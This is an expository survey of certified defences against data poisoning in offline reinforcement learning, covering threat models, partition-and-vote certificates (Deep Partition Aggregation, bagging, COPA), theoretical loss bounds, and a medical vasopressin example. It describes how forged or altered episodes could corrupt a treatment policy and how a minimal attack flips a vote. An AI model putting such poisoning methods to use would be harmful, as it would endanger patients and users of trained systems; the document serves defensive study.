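# Certified robustness of offline-trained policies through dataset partitioning and aggregation

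## Poisoned training data and what a certificate promises

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions, using only records of past decisions and their outcomes. Anyone who can tamper with the records can therefore influence what the program later does. Certified robustness is a proven limit on that influence. It guarantees that tampering below a stated size cannot change a particular decision, or cannot push overall performance below a stated level.

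One way to obtain such a proof is to split the records into separate subsets, train a model on each, and combine the models' outputs by vote. A few bad records can then corrupt only a few votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed this idea for image classifiers, and *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended it to sequential decisions.

### Learning from logged episodes

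Doctors treating septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, normally begin with norepinephrine but have little trial evidence on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to make that choice, using the hospital records of 3,608 patients in California. They divided each patient's stay into one-hour steps, starting an hour after the onset of shock and stopping after 120 hours at the latest.

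The vocabulary of the field maps onto this case directly. The *state* is what the program can see about the patient in a given hour: fixed facts such as age, together with 14 clinical features that change over time. The *action* is to start vasopressin or not. The *reward* is a number for each hour, which here combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. One logged step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, is a *transition*. A whole logged episode, here one hospital stay, is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and it is what the training produces. The *horizon* $H$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and the *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode:

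$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Chance usually plays some part in what happens after an action, so $J(\pi)$ stands for the average return of a policy $\pi$ over that chance. (Many applications, this one included, give later rewards slightly less weight. Nothing below depends on it.)

The policy learned from the hospital records recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients at 227 other hospitals, where clinicians had given it to 31 per cent. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81), though this is an association in observational data. Such a policy could plausibly change how people are treated, and it is learned entirely from the records.

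*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as training on previously collected data, with no further collection during training. This suits medicine, since nobody would let an untrained program experiment on patients in shock. However, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the learner cannot try actions missing from the data to find out what would have followed. Falsified records exploit the same weakness. If a harmless move in a video game is recorded as fatal, a program that learns by playing may eventually try the move and discover the error, but an offline learner cannot check because it has only the log.

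### What the attacker may do

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained system behaves. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning is especially exposed to it, because the data often come from outside parties the user does not know. In the hospital case, an attacker might add invented stays in which patients received vasopressin early and died soon after. A policy trained on those records could learn to withhold the drug. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) report in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a different kind of attack cut the return of trained policies in simulation by up to about 80 per cent. The attack made small distortions to the logs, concentrated on the transitions that influence training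 most.

A proof about poisoning needs a precise account of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. Wu and colleagues allow the attacker to delete trajectories, add new ones, or replace any trajectory with anything. A replacement may contain states that never occur, actions nobody would take, and rewards of any size.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the environment and can see all the logged transitions. The attacker could also know the learning algorithm, the code and which states the defender cares about most. None of this weakens a guarantee that covers every possible altered dataset, because it already covers whichever one the attacker chooses.

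The attacker is limited only in how many trajectories they change, so rewriting a whole hospital stay counts the same as nudging one blood pressure reading in it. This suits tampering during data collection, where one false step can alter everything recorded after it. Liu and colleagues also treat a finer threat model that counts changed transitions individually.

The guarantee assumes that the training procedure runs as intended and that the finished policy acts in a clean environment, where sensor readings are correct and nobody interferes with the outcomes. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee against someone who can modify the training algorithm or alter a large number of trajectories. Judging whether a real adversary fits these limits requires examining the data pipeline, since no theorem can establish it.

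### Counting the damage

The amount of tampering needs a unit. Let $D$ be the clean dataset and $D'$ the poisoned one, each a set of trajectories. Their *symmetric difference* contains every trajectory that belongs to one of the two but not to both:

$$D \ominus D' = (D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D).$$

The *poisoning size*, written $K$, is the number of trajectories in this set. It equals the number of trajectories added plus the number removed. Take a clean dataset of three trajectories, $D = \{A, B, C\}$:

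| What the attacker does | Poisoned dataset | Symmetric difference | Poisoning size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a trajectory $X$ | $\{A, B, C, X\}$ | $\{X\}$ | 1 |
| Removes $C$ | $\{A, B\}$ | $\{C\}$ | 1 |
| Replaces $C$ with $X$ | $\{A, B, X\}$ | $\{C, X\}$ | 2 |
| Changes one reward in $C$, giving $C^*$ | $\{A, B, C^*\}$ | $\{C, C^*\}$ | 2 |

Replacement counts as two changes because it removes the original trajectory and adds a new one. The edit in the last row also counts as two, since changing even one number in a trajectory is equivalent to removing the original and adding the altered version.

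Levine and Feizi used this count for images, where distorting a picture or changing its label likewise adds two, and Wu and colleagues kept it. Liu and colleagues instead count an alteration as one change, the same as an addition or a deletion. If an attacker rewrites 18 of the 3,608 hospital stays, the poisoning size is 36 under the first convention and 18 under the second. The two counts agree for an attack that only adds trajectories. A comparison between published guarantees can therefore be off by a factor of two, depending on the attack.

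### Surviving the known attacks, or all of them

Most defences against poisoning are empirical. Their designers run the attacks they know of and report how well the trained system performed. One example is bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their answers. Levine and Feizi mention that earlier researchers had proposed it as a defence based on experiments, without a proof. Such results can be sound, but they cover only the attacks tested, and an adversary who has read about the defence can design a different attack.

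A *certificate* is a proved statement that holds for every poisoned dataset within a stated poisoning size, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing can't establish a certificate because, even at a poisoning size of one, the attacker may insert any trajectory, which creates too many possible datasets to test. The proof has to come from the way the training procedure uses its data.

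A certificate covers poisoning only up to its stated size. Beyond that size, an attack may succeed, or the policy may still be robust and the proof too weak to show it. A certificate also doesn't show that the policy is good. A program that ignores its training data and always withholds vasopressin is immune to poisoning of any size, but it is useless. A certificate therefore means little unless one also knows how well the policy performs when trained on unpoisoned data.

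### The two guarantees

The one natural thing to certify about an image classifier is that its label for a given image stays the same. A policy acts many times in a row, and its actions matter partly because of what they lead to, so Wu and colleagues define two guarantees.

*Per-state action stability* concerns one decision. In plain words: in this state, the policy takes the same action as it would have taken without the poisoning, provided the attacker changed no more than so many trajectories. To put it formally, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the whole training procedure, which turns a dataset into a policy, so that $\pi = \mathcal{M}(D)$ is the clean policy and $\pi' = \mathcal{M}(D')$ the poisoned one. The action in state $s$ is stable up to $\bar K$ if

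$$\pi'(s) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le \bar K.$$

The number $\bar K$ is the *tolerable poisoning threshold* of that state. It varies from state to state, and $\bar K_t$ denotes its value at step $t$ of an episode. If a policy takes several recent states as input, $s$ stands for that sequence.

The definition starts from a clean dataset, which the defender may not have. The defender can still compute the threshold from a possibly poisoned dataset, because the symmetric difference between two datasets is the same in both directions. For example, a hospital that suspects its records were poisoned can use the records it holds. If the threshold in a given state is 6, and the true records differ from these by at most 6, then a policy trained on the true records would have taken the same action in that state.

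The *return bound* concerns a whole episode. In plain words: however the attacker uses the allowance, the resulting policy still collects at least this much reward on average. Formally, it is a number $\underline{J}_K$ such that

$$J(\pi') \ge \underline{J}_K \quad \text{for every } \pi' = \mathcal{M}(D') \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le K.$$

This certificate gives a lower bound on performance for a chosen poisoning size $K$, whereas action stability is about finding a poisoning size for a given state. At $K = 0$, the best possible bound is the return of the clean policy. Increasing $K$ gives the attacker more options without removing any, so the best possible bound can only fall or stay the same.

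The return bound is less useful to the hospital with suspect records. If it is computed from a poisoned dataset, it limits how badly a policy trained on the clean data could have done, which is hardly the hospital's concern. The bound suits someone who trusts their data and wants to know how much limited tampering later could lower the policy's return.

Under both definitions, the guarantee holds with certainty for every poisoned dataset within the limit. Liu and colleagues later restated the definitions for deliberately randomized training, where each guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for a small chosen $\delta$.

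### Why a policy needs both

Keeping many actions stable does not guarantee a stable return, because some states affect the return much more than others. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, point out that in many tasks a small fraction of states, which they call critical, accounts for most of the return. A robot crossing a wide space can head in many directions and still arrive, but at a narrow doorway only a few actions will work. They define a state as non-critical if each action in a large set loses at most $\varepsilon / H$ in future return compared with the best action. A policy that picked such an action at every one of $H$ steps would lose at most $\varepsilon$ in total.

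Poisoning could therefore change a policy's action at most steps of an episode with almost no effect on its performance, or make it fail by changing a single action. The extreme case is the cliff-walking task, a standard test in which one wrong step at any point sends the agent over the edge. Wu and colleagues describe a milder case in the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks and a wrong move matters most when the ball is approaching the paddle. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the traffic looks much the same everywhere and few moments are as sensitive to a wrong move.

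A changed action also undermines the thresholds computed for later steps. Suppose someone runs the clean policy once and computes the threshold $\bar K_t$ at each of 100 steps. If the environment is deterministic and the poisoning size is no larger than the smallest of the 100 thresholds, the poisoned policy takes the same first action, reaches the same second state, and so on to the end, so the return is unchanged. But if the poisoning size exceeds even one threshold, the policy may take a different action at that step and reach states the clean run never visited, where the remaining thresholds no longer apply. This can happen even if the other 99 thresholds are very high. Wu and colleagues also expect the delicate states to have low thresholds, which makes the smallest threshold a poor one to rely on.

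A return bound avoids this problem by covering wherever the episode may lead, but one terrible action can barely change the return, which is summed over many steps and averaged over chance. Wu and colleagues give the example of a car braking when it sees pedestrians. If the reward is mostly for making progress along the road, a policy could fail to brake once in a long drive and still stay above a fairly high return bound. Ruling out that failure requires a guarantee about the action in that state.

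## 2020 and 2021: Voting classifiers and the first theory of corrupted offline data

In 2020, researchers developed a way to compute certificates against general poisoning, but only for classifiers. In 2021, other researchers proved the first limits on learning policies from corrupted offline data, though their theorems did not give a numerical value for any particular policy.

### Splitting the data and counting votes

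Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method, first splits the training images into $u$ disjoint partitions. It assigns each image to a partition using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by $u$ and take the remainder. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixel values sum to 101,325 goes to partition 25.

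The rule that assigns each image to a partition must depend only on the image itself. If the defender assigned images to the 50 partitions in rotation, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would shift every later image into the next partition, changing all 50.

The defender then trains a separate classifier on each partition. The same partition must always produce the same classifier, but neural network training normally involves chance, so Levine and Feizi sort the images before training and set the random seed from the partition's number. Giving every classifier the same seed usually made the vote slightly less accurate, apparently because the classifiers then made more of the same mistakes. Each classifier votes on the label for a new image, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

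The certificate comes from counting the classifiers an attack can change. Adding or removing one sample changes only one partition, so a poisoning size of $K$ changes at most $K$ classifiers. The others are the same as they would have been without the attack, so they vote the same way.

Suppose 25 classifiers look at a picture of a road sign. Fifteen vote "stop", eight vote "yield" and two vote for something else, so the vote margin is 7. The worst thing a corrupted classifier can do is switch from "stop" to "yield", which cuts the margin by two. After three switches the count is 12 to 11 and "stop" still wins. After four it is 11 to 12. The label is therefore certified up to a poisoning size of 3. If the vote had been 14 to 8, three switches would produce a tie at 11, and the result would depend on which label comes first. In general, if $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning label $c$ on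 image $x$, the certified size is

$$\bar K(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

This argument assumes that the attacker completely controls every classifier whose training data they alter. That can make it pessimistic, since one bad image among a thousand often won't change a classifier's vote. The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger pattern to the test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger can't fool a cleanly trained model on its own.

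### What the vote certified, and what it cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The last column below gives the poisoning size at which half of the test images were still correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Partitions | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
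|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The certified size cannot exceed $u/2$, so a large certificate needs many partitions, but more partitions leave fewer images in each. On MNIST, the vote stays accurate even when the partitions are small. A classifier trained on about 20 digits is right half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together are right 93 per cent of the time, because their mistakes are spread over different labels. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 made the vote less accurate and the certificates smaller. With 1,000 partitions, the vote got fewer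 than half the images right even without an attack, so there was no median to report.

The best certified size is only about 0.85 per cent of the training set on MNIST and about 0.02 per cent on CIFAR-10. Since an altered image counts as two changes, a certified size of 9 covers only four altered images.

Levine and Feizi report no accuracy for a single network trained on all the images, so the table shows how accuracy falls as the number of partitions grows, but not the total accuracy lost by splitting the data. A variant of their method gives some idea of that loss. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every classifier can safely learn general visual features from all the unlabelled images, and needs its own partition only for the labels. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, this variant reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.2 per cent for the original method. The two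 versions use different networks, which may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from training each classifier on too few images.

### Random subsets and probabilistic certificates

At about the same time, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging, until then only an empirical defence, also yields certificates. In bagging, each classifier trains on $k$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from all $n$. One poisoned example can land in any number of these subsamples, but the probability that it reaches any given classifier is capped.

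If the attacker has altered $r$ examples, a random subsample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^k$. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a classifier trained on a random clean subsample picks the winning label, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks the runner-up. In the worst case every contaminated classifier switches from one to the other. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the winning label is safe as long as

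$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

The argument is the same as before, with probabilities in place of votes. On MNIST with $k = 100$ and 100 altered examples, about 15 per cent of subsamples are contaminated, so an image needs a gap of about 0.31 to be certified. Jia and colleagues found that 91.1 per cent of test images had the correct label and a large enough gap. On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, bagging certified 96.95 per cent of images against 50 poisoned examples. Two older approaches certified none: training with differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit the influence of any one record, and randomly flipping features and labels.

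The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can train a classifier on every possible subsample. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 and used them to estimate bounds on $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that even one certificate in the test set is wrong is at most 0.1 per cent. That risk comes from the defender's random choice of subsamples, so an attacker cannot increase it. The certificate also describes a vote over all possible subsamples, which the 1,000 trained classifiers only approximate. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies the classifiers that the defender deploys, but it needs deterministic training, whereas bagging also works with randomized training.

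Disjoint subsets spread the poison as widely as possible, but Levine and Feizi calculated that this makes little difference. With 60,000 examples, 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels, random subsets expose 15.4 per cent of classifiers to the poison and disjoint ones at most 16.7 per cent. Levine and Feizi also report larger median certificates than bagging on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, so for attacks that alter examples, a fair comparison requires halving Levine and Feizi's certificates.

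### The loss that no offline learner can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how good a policy any algorithm could learn from corrupted logs. Their attacker could inspect the logged transitions and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with arbitrary ones. They measured the damage as the *suboptimality gap*, the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the learned one.

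They study linear Markov decision processes, a simplified kind of environment in which $d$ known numbers, called features, describe each pair of state and action. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The simplest example is an environment with few enough states and actions to list every pair in a table. Each pair then has its own feature, and $d$ is the number of pairs.

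For this setting Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $dH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the horizon. The proof is easiest to follow in the table case. With 20 pairs, at least one accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the log, so an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the log can falsify a fifth of that pair's records. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can shift the pair's average reward by 0.2. Suppose another action's true reward lies halfway between the pair's real average and its falsified one. The learner cannot tell whether the log is clean, in which case the pair's action is better, or falsified, in which case the other is. Whichever it chooses, it is wrong in one of the two cases, and the resulting loss can recur up to $H$ times in an episode.

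More data doesn't help, because the attacker controls a fraction of the log, however long it is. A better choice of what to log doesn't help either, since some pair always has the smallest share. The factor $d$ is striking because in ordinary robust statistics, such as estimating an average from partly corrupted data, the error need not grow with the number of dimensions. It arises here because an offline learner has to estimate many rewards from one log, and the attacker can concentrate on the reward with the least data.

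Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating the value of each action with regression that resists outliers. If the log covers every direction of the feature space well, the gap grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If the log covers only what some good policy would do, the algorithm must also lower its value estimates for actions with little data, and the guaranteed gap grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which at 1 per cent corruption is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

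### In what sense offline learning is harder

Corruption also limits online learners, which can act in the environment while they learn. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) shows that if an attacker corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the learning episodes, no algorithm can consistently get closer to the optimum than order $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data. This lower bound has no factor of $d$. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had shown that an online algorithm could reach it without extra help, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that offline learning is harder.

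Their better evidence concerns a learner that doesn't know how much of its data is corrupt. Suppose a log of 1,000 one-step episodes contains action A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.75, and action B 900 times, with an average of 0.5. If the log is clean, A is better. But if an attacker changed 50 of A's rewards from 0 to 1, A's true average is 0.25 and B is better. An algorithm that approaches the best policy on every clean dataset, given enough data, has to choose A, so it does badly if the log was corrupt. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dilemma unless the log has full coverage.

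An online learner can try A several hundred more times. The attacker's share of the records on A then shrinks towards the overall corruption rate, and the observed average moves closer to the true one. Some online algorithms do not need $\varepsilon$ as an input, although the one that withstands a constant fraction of corruption must be given a suitable exploration policy.

The example also limits the poisoning size that any certificate could cover. Replacing 50 records counts as a poisoning size of 100. A learner that picks the action with the higher average chooses A from one log and B from the other, so no valid certificate for its choice can reach 100 on either log. A learner could avoid this limit only by choosing the same action on both logs, ignoring evidence that should change its choice.

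### Why the theory gives no number for a trained network

The theorems don't give the return that a neural network trained on logged episodes would still achieve if 1 per cent of the log were false. They apply to particular algorithms in linear environments, and Zhang and colleagues note that they had no offline version for neural networks. The bounds also contain unspecified constants and depend on how well the clean data cover the environment, which the user of a corrupted log cannot observe.

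Even with all of those available, the result would only be a distance from the optimal policy's return, and nobody knows that return in a realistic task. Being within 10 points of the optimal return guarantees a return of 2 if the optimum is 12, but 490 if it is 500. The return bound defined in the previous section is instead an amount of reward.

The theory is also much less informative about how large the damage is than about how it grows. An easy case might have 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, 20 features, ideal coverage and one record in a thousand corrupted. Leaving out constants and noise, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is then of order $H^3 d \varepsilon$, or 20,000, when the highest possible return is 100. The lower bound, $dH\varepsilon$, is 2.

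Later work has widened the theory without changing this. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond linear environments by giving less weight to data points where the model's uncertainty is high. Its corruption term matches the known lower bound in the linear case, but the learner must know the total amount of corruption, which the paper defines differently from Zhang and colleagues. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) treats problems where the number of features, $d$, exceeds the number of logged episodes but only $s$ features matter. Under partial coverage, its bound grows with $\sqrt{s\varepsilon}$ instead of depending on $d$, but it requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. With a more practical estimator, the dependence on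 $\varepsilon$ weakens to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or about 0.32 for 1 per cent corruption, and one step of the algorithm still has no known efficient solution. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents learning from people's preferences and finds the same pattern, with a loss roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ under full coverage and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under weaker coverage.

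At the end of 2021, anyone who had trained an image classifier on partitions could count votes to find how much poisoning each predicted label would withstand. Wu and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning method with "practically computable certified robustness" against poisoning. The vote-counting argument does not depend on what the models learn, so it could apply to trajectories as easily as to images. On its own, it protects single actions but not the return of an episode.

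## 2022: Splitting trajectories and certifying single actions

COPA, which Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, applies the vote to actions instead of image labels. The defender splits the logged episodes into $u$ partitions and trains one policy on each, and these subpolicies vote on the action in each state. Wu and colleagues devised three ways of counting the votes. The simplest, Per-State Partition Aggregation (PARL), counts only the votes for the current state.

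### From one log to many subpolicies

Let $h$ be a hash function that turns a whole trajectory $\tau$ into a whole number. The partitions, numbered from 0 to $u-1$, are

$$D_i = \{\tau \in D : h(\tau) \equiv i \ (\mathrm{mod}\ u)\}.$$

Partition $i$ holds the trajectories whose hash leaves remainder $i$ after division by $u$, so every trajectory belongs to exactly one partition. The defender runs an offline learning algorithm $\mathcal{M}_0$ on each partition separately to obtain the subpolicies $\pi_i = \mathcal{M}_0(D_i)$.

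COPA works with almost any training algorithm. Its proof does not depend on the network, the training objective or the dynamics of the environment, so the environment need not be linear, as the 2021 theory required. COPA does require a fixed set of discrete actions. If the action were a steering angle, 50 subpolicies would hardly ever choose exactly the same number, so there would be almost no matching votes to count.

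With a list of actions, the number of votes for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$n_a(s) = \left|\{i : \pi_i(s) = a\}\right|,$$

and the aggregated policy takes the action with the most votes, with the same rule for ties as before.

The defender has to keep all $u$ subpolicies and run each of them at every step. Certification then adds almost no computation, because the vote that picks the action also gives the tolerable poisoning threshold for that state. Wu and colleagues compute the thresholds while playing an episode. At each state, they count the votes, record the threshold and take the winning action. They don't need to simulate attacks or retrain anything.

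### Why each episode stays in one piece

The attacker is limited to poisoning a certain number of trajectories, but each may contain many transitions. If the defender scattered the transitions of each trajectory over all the partitions, a single poisoned trajectory could therefore affect every subpolicy. Many offline algorithms would still run on data split this way, because they draw single transitions from the log in random order.

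Suppose one bad episode has 1,000 transitions and the defender hashes each of them separately into 50 partitions. A given transition misses a given partition with probability 49/50. All 1,000 miss it with probability

$$\left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 2 in a billion. One episode would therefore reach practically every subpolicy. Since the proof has to assume that the attacker controls any subpolicy whose data they touched, it could not guarantee a single action against even one bad episode.

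Even a short episode can reach many partitions. In Highway, a driving simulator that Wu and colleagues use, an episode lasts at most 30 steps. Thirty transitions assigned at random to 50 partitions would reach about 23 of them on average. An attacker who chooses the contents of each transition could send all 30 to different partitions, which would reach a majority of the voters.

If an episode stays whole, it can affect only one partition, however long it is. A forged episode of a million steps may ruin one subpolicy, but it leaves the other 49 unchanged. Keeping episodes whole also gives some protection against an attacker who alters individual transitions. Each altered transition belongs to one trajectory, and altering a trajectory changes at most two partitions, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

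The unit could also be larger than an episode. If a hospital worried that an entire clinic might be sending false records, it could hash a verified clinic number instead of each patient's stay. All of a clinic's stays would then go to the same partition, and the same proof would bound the damage in terms of the number of bad clinics. However, the partitions would be less even.

### The hash in practice

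In Atari games, where each state is an image of the screen, Wu and colleagues add up the pixel values of all the frames in an episode, as Levine and Feizi did for single images. In Highway, the states are lists of decimal numbers that give the vehicles' positions and speeds, but the hash only works on whole numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore split the 32 bits that store each decimal into two 16-bit halves, read each half as a whole number, and add up all the resulting numbers.

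Anyone can compute this hash and manipulate it. For example, making one pixel slightly brighter moves an episode to the next partition. The defence does not depend on keeping the hash secret, because the proof already assumes that every bad episode lands in the partition where it does the most harm.

The hash needs to spread honest episodes fairly evenly, since a subpolicy trained on few episodes is likely to be poor. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of uneven partitions in the version of their method that defends only against false labels, where they could compare hashing with an exactly even split. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, the classifiers averaged 80.8 per cent accuracy with even partitions and 78.6 per cent with hashed ones. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the difference was under 0.1 percentage points.

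The hash that Wu and colleagues chose depends only on the states in an episode, not on its actions or rewards. If an attacker falsifies only the rewards, the episode stays in its original partition and affects one subpolicy instead of two. A threshold of 8 therefore covers eight episodes with false rewards, whereas the general theorem guarantees only four because it counts each altered episode as two changes.

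### What the training must satisfy

As with images, the partition a trajectory goes into must depend on that trajectory alone. This rules out some ways of balancing partition sizes. If the defender capped each partition at 2,500 episodes and moved any overflow to the next one, a single added episode could push another out of a full partition, which could push out a third, changing many partitions.

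Each subpolicy must also learn only from its own partition of the log. This rule is easy to break by accident. Levine and Feizi noticed that the image-classification code they built on rescaled every picture with constants computed from the entire training set, so they changed it to compute the constants separately for each partition. The same mistake could be severe in reinforcement learning. If the defender divided all rewards by the largest one in the log, a single forged reward of a billion would shrink the genuine rewards in every partition to almost nothing. The defender can safely use constants fixed in advance and anything learned from outside data that the attacker cannot reach.

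Finally, training must be deterministic. Wu and colleagues write the learning algorithm as a mathematical function from a set of trajectories to a policy, so their theorem assumes determinism. A defender who fixes the random seed, as Levine and Feizi did for images, must make sure the seed controls the network's starting weights and every random draw from the log during training. Otherwise a subpolicy could change its vote between two runs on identical data, and the number of bad trajectories would no longer limit the number of changed votes.

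### From votes to a threshold

The counting argument is the one for images. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ satisfy $|D \ominus D'| \le K$, at most $K$ partitions differ between them, so at most $K$ subpolicies change their votes. Let $a$ be the action that wins under $D$, and let $a'$ be a rival. In the worst case $a$ loses $K$ votes and $a'$ gains them, so $a$ is sure to stay ahead of $a'$ under $D'$ as long as

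$$n_a(s) - K \ \ge\ n_{a'}(s) + K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Solving for $K$, taking the most dangerous rival and rounding down to a whole number gives the threshold at step $t$:

$$\bar K_t = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a(s_t) - \max_{a' \neq a}\left(n_{a'}(s_t) + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

This is the formula of Deep Partition Aggregation with actions in place of labels.

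The road-crossing game Freeway has three actions, numbered here as 0 for waiting, 1 for moving forward and 2 for moving back. Ties go to the lower number. If 31 of 50 subpolicies vote to move forward at some moment, 14 to wait and 5 to move back, then waiting has the second-most votes and would win a tie with moving forward, so the threshold is $\lfloor (31 - (14 + 1))/2 \rfloor = 8$. The table shows the effect of switching subpolicies from moving forward to waiting, as an attacker might.

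| Subpolicies switched | Wait | Forward | Back | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 31 | 5 | Forward |
| 8 | 22 | 23 | 5 | Forward |
| 9 | 23 | 22 | 5 | Wait |

With a threshold of 8, an attacker can add eight episodes, delete eight, or rewrite any four, and the policy will still move forward. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues give an example in which six subpolicies split three to three between two actions. The tie-breaking rule picks an action, but the threshold is 0 and the choice has no guarantee, because an attacker who controls one subpolicy can make the vote four to two for the other action.

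### A ceiling set by the number of partitions

The limit of $u/2$ applies here too, so with 50 partitions no state can have a threshold above 25. A larger log may improve the subpolicies and make them agree more often, but only increasing the number of partitions raises the limit.

The ceiling is often a tiny share of the data. Wu and colleagues trained on 121,892 logged episodes of Freeway and 209,049 of Breakout. A ceiling of 25 is about 0.02 per cent of the Freeway log and 0.01 per cent of the Breakout log, the same shares they report for the largest thresholds in their experiments. They compare these shares with Levine and Feizi's certificate for traffic signs, which covers about 0.05 per cent of the training images, and suggest that certifying against poisoning may be intrinsically difficult. They may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because with 50 partitions the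 shares could not have been much higher even if every subpolicy had agreed in every state.

The hospital log described earlier is much smaller, with 3,608 stays. Fifty partitions would hold about 72 stays each, and a ceiling of 25 would be 0.7 per cent of the log, or 12 rewritten stays. The share is larger only because each subpolicy has much less data to learn from.

This trade-off is the same for a log of any size. To certify against a poisoning size equal to a share $p$ of $N$ trajectories, the defender needs at least $2pN$ partitions, so the average partition can hold no more than

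$$\frac{N}{2pN} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

trajectories. For 1 per cent, that is 50 trajectories per subpolicy. For 0.1 per cent, it is 500. Collecting more data does raise the absolute number of bad episodes that the vote can withstand, provided that the defender adds partitions in proportion. It doesn't relax the limit on how many episodes each subpolicy may see for a given share. Whether the method can protect against, say, one false episode in a hundred therefore depends on whether the task is simple enough to learn from 50 episodes.

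### How tight the threshold is

Wu and colleagues prove that no proof can give a larger threshold from the same votes without using some additional fact about the learning algorithm. For any state with threshold $\bar K_t$, they construct a learning algorithm and a poisoned dataset with poisoning size $\bar K_t + 1$ for which the action changes.

In the Freeway example, where the threshold is 8, the attacker needs nine changes. They pick nine of the 31 partitions whose subpolicies vote to move forward and add one forged episode to each. There are always enough such partitions, because the threshold is never more than half the winner's votes. Each forged episode has a single transition, in which the player waits in exactly this state and receives an enormous reward. The attacker adjusts the episode's other details until it hashes to the right partition.

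The proof uses a crude algorithm that finds the recorded state closest to the current one and takes the action with the highest recorded reward there. The forged transition matches the current state exactly and has the highest reward in the partition, so the subpolicy now votes to wait. When nine votes switch this way, the tally goes from 31–14 to 22–23 and the action changes.

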